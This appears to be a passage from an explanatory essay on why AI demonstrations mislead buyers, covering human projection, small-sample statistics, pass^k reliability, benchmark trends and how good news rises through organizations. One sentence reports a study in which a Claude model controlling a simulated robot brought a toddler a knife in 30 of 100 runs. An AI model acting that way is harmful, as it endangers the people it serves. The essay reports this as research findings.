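*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) proposes that people make these generalizations because of "human projection", the assumption that whatever is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI system.

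Their model has two parts. In the first, people judge an AI system much as examiners judge students, by placing it on a single scale of ability and placing tasks on a single scale of difficulty. Success on a hard task is then strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. In the second, people get the difficulty scale partly from their own experience:

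perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The degree of projection, λ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

One study used 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests to compare ChatGPT's performance with people's predictions of it. ChatGPT, using the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5, got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. Its success rate was about the same on questions that people found easy and those they found hard. But the 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest.

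Their average prediction was 80%, almost exactly right, because they were overconfident about the easy questions and underconfident about the hard ones, and these errors nearly canceled out. Projection therefore doesn't always produce overconfidence, but it does when someone sees a success on a hard task and then gives the system easy ones.

Participants in the experiment also saw ChatGPT's answer to one question and then revised their prediction for another. Success on a question that most people fail raised their expectations more than success on an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates imply that the increase is about 13 percentage points larger when 87% of people get the question wrong than when 7% do. A presenter with time for only one task would therefore raise expectations more by choosing one that the audience would find very difficult. In the experiment, the question's difficulty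 for people should have made no difference to the predictions, because it was almost unrelated to ChatGPT's results. The participants' reasoning would be sound for a system that does poorly on the same tasks as people.

#### All or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that an organization that fully projects human difficulty onto AI will never settle on using AI for only some of its tasks, even when that is the best policy. Suppose AI is better than people at the hard task and worse at the easy one. A firm that tries it on the hard task sees it beat its staff, concludes that it has more ability than they do, and gives it the easy task too. A firm that tries it on the easy task sees it do worse than its staff and stops using it. Never using AI is also stable, because a firm that doesn't use it sees no evidence that could change its mind. In an extension where the technology keeps improving, projection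 makes firms adopt AI too late and then use it for too much.

In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times between giving a mathematics problem to a person and giving it to an AI system, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the high-school problems. For half of the participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the rest, it was a "black box". At the end, 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group chose the best policy, while 34% and 15%, respectively, gave the AI both kinds of problem.

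These groups had only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier sample of 309, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but the share choosing the best policy was no higher, apparently because many participants misjudged which problems people find hard. More than half of the Morgan group chose partial adoption, so complete projection can't describe most people.

In this experiment, with ten problems of each kind, the best policy solves 14.4 on average. Giving everything to the AI solves 13.2, and giving everything to people solves 10.1. Refusing to use the AI at all would therefore have been a much bigger mistake than the one the enthusiasts made.

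#### Newer tests

More recent evidence for projection is mixed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with errors on either the simplest or the most complicated ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it worked. If they projected human difficulty, errors on simple diagrams should have lowered their bids more. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complicated ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Which diagrams had errors did have a small effect on how useful people said they expected AI to be. The result may be weak because participants saw the ten attempts in order of difficulty, so they could learn the pattern and had less need to guess it.

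In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. If a participant's estimate of the system's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3–4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues think rational users would start afresh with each task. This seems too strict for real products, since a model that is good at one task is often better than average at others. But in this experiment, the researchers had set the system's accuracy separately for each task, and people still carried their impressions over.

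### Small samples and unusual cases

People made similar mistakes long before AI systems existed. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) asked psychologists about an experiment on 20 people that had produced a statistically significant result (z = 2.23, where z measures how far a result is from zero relative to chance variation). They asked how likely it was that a second group of 10 people would give a significant result when analyzed separately. The median answer was 85%.

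The correct answer is a little under half. If the true effect were the size seen in the 20 people, a group of 10 would on average produce z = 2.23 × √(10 ÷ 20), or about 1.58, which is just below the 1.645 needed for significance. The respondents were attending professional psychology meetings and knew the statistics, but they greatly overestimated how reliably a small sample would reproduce the first result.

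Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found similar errors among people paid for accuracy. Participants expected short runs of coin flips to be more evenly split between heads and tails than they are. They made the opposite mistake with large samples, underestimating how likely these were to be close to half heads. If buyers think the same way about software, they will infer too much from a salesperson's demonstration and too little from a test with a thousand cases, and may not give an engineer time to run the test.

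Telling people that a case is unusual may do little to stop them from generalizing from it. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) gave people a story about a woman on welfare and told some that she was typical of recipients and others that she was atypical. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook summary, the story made attitudes toward welfare more negative in both groups. In a second experiment, people watched a videotaped interview with a supposed prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal. The interview affected their opinion of prison guards in general, even when the researchers told them that this guard was atypical.

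Hamill and colleagues warned people that a case was unrepresentative, much like the "results not typical" warning in an advertisement's small print. Many people generalized from the case anyway, so selection neglect doesn't fully explain the error.

### Does vividness persuade?

There is only weak evidence that vividness itself changes people's judgments, even though it is a popular explanation for why demonstrations persuade. A robot pouring a drink is more memorable than a table of error rates, but that may not be what makes it persuasive.

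Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on vividness in 1982, in "Stalking the Elusive 'Vividness' Effect". Most compared a dull version of some information with one made vivid by concrete language, pictures or video, and most found little or no difference in persuasion. Case histories did tend to influence people more than statistics, but Taylor and Thompson didn't think this showed an effect of vividness, because people might just make poor use of statistics.

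Later reviews are more favorable to vividness but still don't support the popular claim. In a meta-analysis, Blondé and Girandola (2016) found that vividness had a positive effect on average. Allen and Preiss (1997) found that statistical evidence was slightly more persuasive than stories. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that in health messages, statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. Freling and colleagues (2020) found that anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally involved, for example when an issue concerned their own health or a serious threat, and that statistics were more persuasive when they weren't.

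A company choosing accounting software is probably closer to the unemotional case, while a hospital director watching an AI system find a tumor that a radiologist missed may be closer to the emotional one. None of these reviews covered product demonstrations, so it would be rash to conclude much more from them.

A short written description can also raise expectations of an AI system. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six language models after reading a page that gave a model's name, its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. Some people read about a better model than the one they were using, and others read about a worse one. Before use, the first group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the second group rated theirs at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close, even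 though the description had no effect on the quality of the work people produced with the model. One sentence in the paper puts the first survey before the description, in which case the description couldn't have caused the initial gap. In the rest of the paper, the description comes first. If that order is right, reading the page was enough to change people's expectations.

Unlike a vivid story, a demonstration contains evidence, because the robot really did pour the drink. People go wrong mainly in what else they infer from that success, and they would face the same problem if it were presented less vividly.

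### Failures change minds too, if people see them

People can also lose confidence in an AI system, sometimes enough to stop using it after a silly mistake. They often react more to failures than to successes. When Vafa and colleagues ran BERT on 10,000 random pairs of questions, it predicted an average chance of 0.46 that a person would revise their opinion after a wrong answer, and 0.32 after a right one. These figures count changes of any size, so they don't show whether wrong or right answers lead to bigger changes.

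The best-known evidence that people overreact to failures comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who named the effect algorithm aversion. Participants could tie their pay to forecasts from either a statistical model or a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. They forgave a person more readily than a model for the same mistake.

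Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect with Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions and is usually accurate. They showed parents equally useless answers from the chatbot, some with mistakes a person might make and others with bizarre ones. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it would be an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food would be a bizarre one. Of the parents who saw understandable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw bizarre ones. Skeptics who dismiss a model because it can't count the letters in a word make the same inference from a bizarre mistake, and they may be rejecting a system that would do their work well.

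Aversion isn't universal, and in the diagram experiment people reacted to errors quite mildly. Anthis and colleagues found average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors in ten attempts. A participant who expected to do as well as the demonstration, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain why their bids started so low, but not why four extra errors reduced them by only 6 cents. Biswas and colleagues also found that people learned slowly, revising their estimates at about half the rate that Bayes' rule requires.

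People can't react to failures they don't see. Suppose a system succeeds on seven tasks out of ten. If the BERT averages applied to each result, an audience member who saw all ten would, on average, change her mind 2.2 times because of a success (7 × 0.32) and 1.4 times because of a failure (3 × 0.46). If the company cuts the three failures from the demonstration, she sees only the results that could make her more confident. Presenters most want to cut mistakes on easy tasks, which lowered people's expectations the most in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment.

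The customer will see the failures eventually, after she has paid. She may then abandon a system worth keeping, because an error is more of a shock to someone who has only seen successes. A vendor could prevent this by showing the errors from the start, but Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that its customers might well choose a worse product whose mistakes they hadn't seen.

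## Why one good run says little about thousands of runs

Suppose an airline watches an AI agent handle a refund request. The agent looks up the booking, applies the airline's rules and pays back the right amount. The demonstration was a single unedited take, and the airline plans to use the agent only for refunds, so it doesn't have to guess how the agent would do at other work. But the airline has seen the agent handle only one request, and it gets 5,000 a month.

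An agent that receives 5,000 requests a month will get about 50 wrong if it handles 99% correctly, and about 1,000 wrong if it handles 80% correctly. A single demonstration will probably go well in either case.

### At least once, or every time

Researchers have two measures for repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for a company that records several attempts and shows the best one. The formula for pass^k is simpler:

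pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.1^8, or 99.999999%), but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times (0.9^8).

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Eight successes in eight (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 6% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
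| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99% |

Pass@k is a reasonable measure when somebody can easily recognize a success. In 2021 Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested Codex, an early model for writing code, on short programming problems with automatic tests. It solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts. A programmer who has the tests can discard the programs that fail and keep one that passes.

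An airline can't process a customer's refund eight times and keep the best result. For this kind of work, pass^k is more useful because it measures how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. Researchers at the software company Sierra introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a simulation in which agents deal with the customers of an online shop or an airline. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for fewer than 25% of the tasks.

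The independence assumption also fails in those results. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have managed eight out of eight on only 2% of them (0.61^8). It did much better because the tasks varied in difficulty, and it nearly always succeeded on some and nearly always failed on others.

Agents with the same average can therefore be very different to work with. A uniform agent might succeed 90% of the time on every kind of refund, while a patchy agent always succeeds on nine kinds out of ten and always fails on the tenth, say bookings made through a travel agency. If all ten kinds are equally common, both agents average 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the uniform agent and 90% for the patchy one. Once the airline had found the problem, it could safely use the patchy agent by sending travel-agency bookings to its staff. But a demonstration is unlikely to reveal the problem, because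 the vendor chooses the booking.

### Many steps in a row

The same multiplication applies to the steps within a task. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the result, the agent completes the task with probability p^n. With 20 steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes 82% of tasks, and one that succeeds 95% of the time finishes 36%. To finish 95% of these tasks, an agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time. An audience that sees an agent do one step well can easily expect far too much of it on the whole task.

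This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Both assumptions are often wrong. An agent that misreads the booking at the start may get every later step wrong too. When errors cluster in a few tasks, the same number of errors spoils fewer tasks, so the agent finishes more tasks than the calculation predicts.

An agent's ability to recover from failures can matter even more. Suppose an agent fails at 5% of steps but notices and repairs four-fifths of those failures. Only 1% of steps then end in an unrepaired failure, and its success rate on 20-step tasks rises from 36% to 82%.

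Skeptics have sometimes overstated the problem of compounding errors. In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that each word a language model produces has some chance of introducing an error, so the chance that an answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. The math was right, but it assumed that models couldn't correct their errors. Agents now write many thousands of words of reasoning and code during a single task, fixing mistakes as they go, and often succeed.

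### What a flawless record proves

The airline could ask for more than one refund. Suppose that it picks 20 requests at random from last month's and the agent gets them all right. If the agent's failure rate is f, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − f)^20. At the usual 95% confidence level, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is:

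f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

After 20 perfect refunds, the airline therefore can't rule out an agent that would get about 700 wrong every month.

| Successes in a row, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence | Wrong refunds per 5,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4,750 |
| 3 | 63% | 3,160 |
| 10 | 26% | 1,290 |
| 20 | 14% | 700 |
| 59 | 5% | 250 |
| 299 | 1% | 50 |
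| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5 |

The airline needs 299 runs without a failure to show that the agent is at least 99% reliable. If the agent fails once, the airline needs 473 runs. For more than about ten flawless runs, three divided by the number of runs closely approximates the failure rate in the middle column.

These are worst cases. If the airline started with no idea of the success rate, its best estimate after 20 successes would be 21 ÷ 22, or about 95%, by Laplace's rule of succession. That estimate may be good enough when errors are easy to correct, but not when a few hundred wrong refunds would prompt a regulator to step in, because the evidence can't yet rule out that many.

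All of this depends on a random sample of real requests, not ones the vendor has rehearsed. The table also counts every failure equally, although overpaying a customer by $10 is much less serious than cancelling a family's flights.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

In their study of 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure these things separately. They ran each task five times, using 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

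Rabanser and colleagues calculated twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same result, by similar actions and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task. Robustness covers how much its success rate drops when instructions, tools or data formats change. Predictability covers whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. The overall score averages the first three groups. They report safety separately because a rare disaster could barely change the average.

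Across 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still performed differently after harmless changes to an instruction's wording. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence was closer to their success rate. On GAIA, though, some of the newest models had become worse at distinguishing their correct answers from wrong ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

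The headline result is easy to misread, because the researchers designed the measures to be independent of how often an agent succeeds. For a task with success rate p, their measure of consistent results is:

(2p − 1)^2

This measure equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% on a task scores 0.64 both before and after, but its chance of succeeding five times in five attempts rises from 0.001% to 59%. An airline would care much more about that rise than about the unchanged score. A company may therefore be able to safely give an agent much more work even if its score on this measure has barely improved.

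Reliability is worth measuring separately because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, two agents with the same average can fail in very different patterns, like the uniform and patchy agents above. One objection is that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway, since an agent that never fails can't be inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for agents that are close to perfect, but they think today's agents are far from that on realistic tasks.

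The study has other limits. It covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and an AI model judged the safety violations. Where they could, the researchers chose a setting that reduces randomness in a model's output, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results may not hold for later ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

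### A car factory and a simulated home

Two robotics results from November 2026 show the difference between a showcase and a measurement. On 10 November Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of its kind. DeepMind had tried it in a proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik at car plants in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

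DeepMind didn't disclose how many trials there were, how long the task took or how fast the production line was moving, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The number of trials affects how precisely we can estimate the success rate. If the robots succeeded in 24 out of 25 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 99.9%. If they succeeded in 960 out of 1,000, it is probably between 95% and 97%.

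The meaning of a 96% success rate also depends on what counted as a success. Suppose a container needs ten brackets. If 96% is the rate for one bracket, the robots would fill only about 66% of containers without an error (0.96^10). If it is the rate for a whole container, they place each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time. A robot that handles one bracket a minute and fails with 4% of them will fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. Those failures might be fine if the robot notices and tries again, but not if a worker has to stop the line each time.

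The bracket result is also weak evidence of how well the model does other jobs. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of DeepMind's own test results for the model. It closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous model scored 0%, 29% and 0%, so this is rapid progress, but the new model still failed at sweeping in almost half its attempts, which is too often for a factory that needs that job done.

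In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted each one in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

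Success rates varied widely between the tasks in that average. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

A video of one of those five successes would have made a good demonstration, but Artificial Analysis also published the failures, which show that these models aren't ready to load dishwashers.

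The average of 61 also comes from a simulated robot, and a real one has to cope with worn joints and slippery plates. It gives every task equal weight, which no household or factory would do. Even Astra's perfect scores come from only ten episodes each, so by the earlier table the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

Anthropic fellows have found that a model's good results in one setting may not carry over to another. In Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues' *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), five Claude models nearly always behaved safely when they answered written questions about six everyday situations, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. At that rate, someone who watched one run would have a 70% chance of not seeing this happen, and someone who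 watched three would have a 34% chance. The researchers designed these scenarios to bring out failures, so 30% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in real homes.

### How quickly the gap can close

The arithmetic so far applies to a system that stays the same. But AI systems keep improving, so a company that insists on 299 successes may finish testing a version that is already out of date. A demonstration proves that something is possible, which can be the most important thing to know about a new technology. In AI, something that works occasionally may work most of the time a year later.

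The Remote Labor Index is probably the most striking example. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or one in forty. Someone who hired that agent after seeing one of its successes would have been badly disappointed. But in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice its figure for the next best models, so anyone who had concluded from the 2.5% that agents wouldn't be doing such work any time soon was wrong within about a year.

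To estimate when AI systems might do this work dependably, it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of success than the success rate, which can't rise above 100%. The odds rose about 27-fold, from 0.0256 (a 2.5% success rate) to 0.704 (41.3%). Another 27-fold rise would take them to about 19, or a success rate of 95%. At the same pace, this would happen around the end of 2027. Reaching 80% (odds of 4) would take only about six months. These dates are very rough, because two results are far too few to establish a trend and the remaining projects may be the hardest.

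METR, a research organization that tests AI models, offers another way to estimate the delay. It works out how long a human expert takes to do each of its tasks, which are mostly in software. It then fits a curve to each agent's results to predict the agent's chance of success on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it predicts 80%.

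In 2025 METR put GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% and 25 minutes for 80%, according to the forum user tdko, in *tdko's shortform*. So if a presenter wanted GPT-5 to succeed four times out of five, she had to choose tasks about 5.5 times shorter than the ones it completed half the time (137 ÷ 25). The delay is the time the 80% horizon needs to grow by that factor:

delay in years = log(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

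The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons are growing about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times a year before 2024, and expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. The delay is the time horizons take to grow 5.5-fold, which is 0.74 years (log(5.5) ÷ log(10)) at 10 times a year and about a year and a half at 3 times a year.

METR's curve has a standard shape (logistic in the logarithm of task length), so these two horizons also imply figures for higher success rates:

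| Success rate wanted on tasks that GPT-5 completed half the time | How many times longer the horizon must become | Delay at 10× growth a year | Delay at 3× growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.5 | 9 months | 19 months |
| 90% | 15 | 14 months | 29 months |
| 99% | 281 | 29 months | 62 months |

The last row is the least certain. Few data points bear on the 99% level, and the choice of curve can change the estimate considerably. If an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, the estimate would fall from 29 months to 22. Still, the last few percentage points may take much longer than the step from 50% to 80%. The speed at which models reached 80% is therefore little reassurance to a buyer who needs 99%.

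Later results suggest that the delay to 80% may be at the short end of this range. Claude Opus 4.6, released about six months after GPT-5, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If its 80% horizon was also 5.5 times shorter, that horizon was about 2 hours 11 minutes, almost as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon. According to a comment on *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the 50% and 80% horizons used to move together but have recently diverged, so this estimate may be too optimistic.

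Even people who expected fast progress have been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls predicting a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. The forecaster doesn't take that figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them.

METR itself has trouble measuring the latest models. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that models had nearly saturated even its expanded set of tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the latest models failed at relatively few of them. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The GPT-5 figures are therefore useful for estimating a delay, but they are a poor guide to what the best models can do in December 2026.

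Robots have recently started to improve quickly too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of benchmark tasks that the best robot-control system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and to 43% in the next three months. This is direct evidence that systems are becoming more dependable, since a single lucky success wouldn't count.

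### Demonstrations that skeptics dismissed

In May 2018 Google played recordings of Duplex, an AI system that phoned a hair salon and a restaurant and sounded human. Axios asked whether Google had staged or edited the calls, noting that the people who answered didn't name their business and that there was no background noise. A year later the New York Times reported, citing Google's figures, that human operators placed about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped in on about 15% of the others, so the system handled about 64% of calls alone (0.75 × 0.85). By spring 2021 Duplex was available in 49 US states.

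In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced impressive pictures but often mixed up which object had which property, and some critics saw this as a basic limitation of the method. The blogger Scott Alexander bet a skeptical reader that by June 2025 a model would correctly draw at least three of five complicated scenes, such as a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder. The model had ten attempts at each scene and needed only one good picture, a measure known as pass@10. Alexander declared victory after three months but had to retract it. In 2025, ChatGPT's image generator drew all five scenes correctly.

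Self-driving cars took much longer. Five vehicles drove themselves around a 132-mile desert course in a US military competition in 2005, but Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. In October 2022, after enthusiasts had been wrong about the date for over a decade, Bloomberg Businessweek ran the headline "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". The skeptics were wrong too, as Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025.

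Household robots are even further behind their predicted dates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

Part of the difference is how reliable a product has to be before anyone can use it. Google could offer Duplex when it handled only 64% of calls alone, because a person could take over the rest and the worst likely outcome was a lost restaurant booking. Waymo couldn't run a taxi without a driver until serious errors were extremely rare, and it took millions of miles of driving to show that they were.

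## How confidence grows as a demonstration is reported upward

In a large organization, the people who watch a demonstration often aren't the ones who approve the purchase. In a hospital, for example, a doctor sees a system work and tells the head of the department, who tells the director, who writes a paper for the board. Each of them shortens the account, so the engineers' doubts may be missing from the board's paper even if nobody has lied.

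### Conclusions without their evidence

In *Organizations*, a classic of management theory first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) use the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from a body of evidence and passing on the conclusion without the evidence. Organizations couldn't work without it, since a board has no time to read test logs. But the board then can't check the conclusion and has to trust whoever drew it.

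Suppose a hospital is testing an AI system that summarizes patients' records:

| Who is reporting | What they report |
|---|---|
| Engineer to project leader | It summarized 45 of 50 records correctly. We chose the records, and three of the five errors left out a drug allergy. |
| Project leader to department head | It was 90% accurate in early tests, with some errors on allergies. |
| Department head to director | Tests are going well, and accuracy is about 90%. |
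| Director to board | Tests have shown that the system works. |

Each line is a fairly natural summary of the one above it, but the board would never guess the first line from the last.

Uncertainty absorption can also make a system look worse than it is. If the department head had worried about the allergies, the board might have heard that the system was unsafe and rejected it, even though it needed only a small fix. Shortening a report makes its readers too certain, but they become too favorable only if people also pass on good news more readily than bad news.

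Demonstrations are one reason confidence grows as results are reported upward. An executive can watch a three-minute demonstration without any training, but usually learns about test results from someone else's summary. The most favorable evidence is therefore the most likely to reach executives unchanged.

### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how the people most certain of the missiles' accuracy figures were those who were committed to the programs but hadn't produced the figures. The engineers who designed and tested the guidance systems knew how much the figures depended on assumptions. The United States tested its missiles over the Pacific, for example, and never on the route over the North Pole to the Soviet Union. Outsiders, such as supporters of bombers, were also doubtful. MacKenzie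 called this pattern the certainty trough, because the committed people in the middle form a dip on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work. Collins's phrase "distance lends enchantment", which suggests that people become more certain the further they are from the work, fits only the first part of that graph, from the engineers to the committed people.

In a company buying an AI system, the managers who sponsor the project and the executives who approve it would be in the trough.

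MacKenzie drew the curve to summarize interviews and documents, not to plot measurements. There are numbers for a similar gap in the space shuttle program. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers were much closer, though still slightly optimistic.

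The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modelers and the atmospheric scientists they deal with. She found it hard to separate the producers of knowledge from its users, partly because people at several sites contribute to the models. Modelers were also sometimes less able than some users to identify their own models' shortcomings. People who build a system know the most about it, but their fondness for it may keep them from seeing its flaws.

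### Why bad news stops on the way up

Few people enjoy giving bad news, even when it isn't their fault. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, after experiments in which people were more willing to give a stranger good news than bad news.

Employees have more to lose by reporting problems than volunteers in an experiment do. In 1962 William Read measured how well 52 pairs of managers and their superiors agreed about the subordinate's problems at work. The more the subordinate wanted promotion, the less accurately the superior understood those problems (a correlation of −0.41). In a 2003 study, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as negative or as a troublemaker.

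Software projects have the same problem. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) asked project managers how they reported progress to their superiors, and estimated that 60% of reports were biased. Optimistic bias was about twice as common as pessimistic bias. Some managers distort their reports by exaggerating difficulties rather than keeping quiet about them.

Even a mild reluctance has a large effect when a report passes through several people. Suppose that four people stand between the engineers and the board. Each passes on bad news 70% of the time and otherwise turns it into good news, while good news always gets through. Bad news then reaches the board only 24% of the time (0.7^4). If half of all such projects are in trouble, the chance that a project with a good report is sound is:

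0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76) = 57%

With only one such person in between, the chance would be 77%. The board has the same problem as a buyer who sees the best of several attempts, because it would probably have received a good report either way.

### IBM Watson at MD Anderson

IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer system, beat two champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy! in February 2011. This was a real contest, like AlphaGo's later match against Lee Sedol, but it was much better evidence of Watson's ability in trivia than in medicine. Cancer specialists often disagree about the best treatment, whereas a quiz question has one agreed answer, and a patient's record is much messier than a quiz clue.

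The day after the win, Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported that IBM planned to apply Watson to medical diagnosis. In June 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas System, signed a contract with IBM. They planned to build the Oncology Expert Advisor, which would read patients' records and the medical literature and suggest treatments. Doctors in ordinary hospitals would then use it to give the same kind of care as MD Anderson.

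#### Did the quiz show influence the decision?

Watson's Jeopardy! win helped promote the MD Anderson project. MD Anderson (2013) recalled "IBM Watson's triumph" in its press release announcing the project. The Texas Tribune (2013) introduced Watson as the computer best known for winning the show, and Texas Medical Center's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014) credited the win to the same computing power that MD Anderson was now using.

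All of this publicity came more than a year after the contract. In the Texas Medical Center article, IBM vice president Steve Gold said the partnership was founded instead on the chance to combine "two really big, bold visions": ending cancer and creating a new generation of computing. The written request for more money that went to the university's governing board in 2014 didn't mention Jeopardy! at all.

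No one has proved that the quiz show persuaded MD Anderson to sign. It probably helped, because Watson would have been far less famous without it, but documents from the time don't show that anyone treated the win as evidence about cancer care.

#### What the board read

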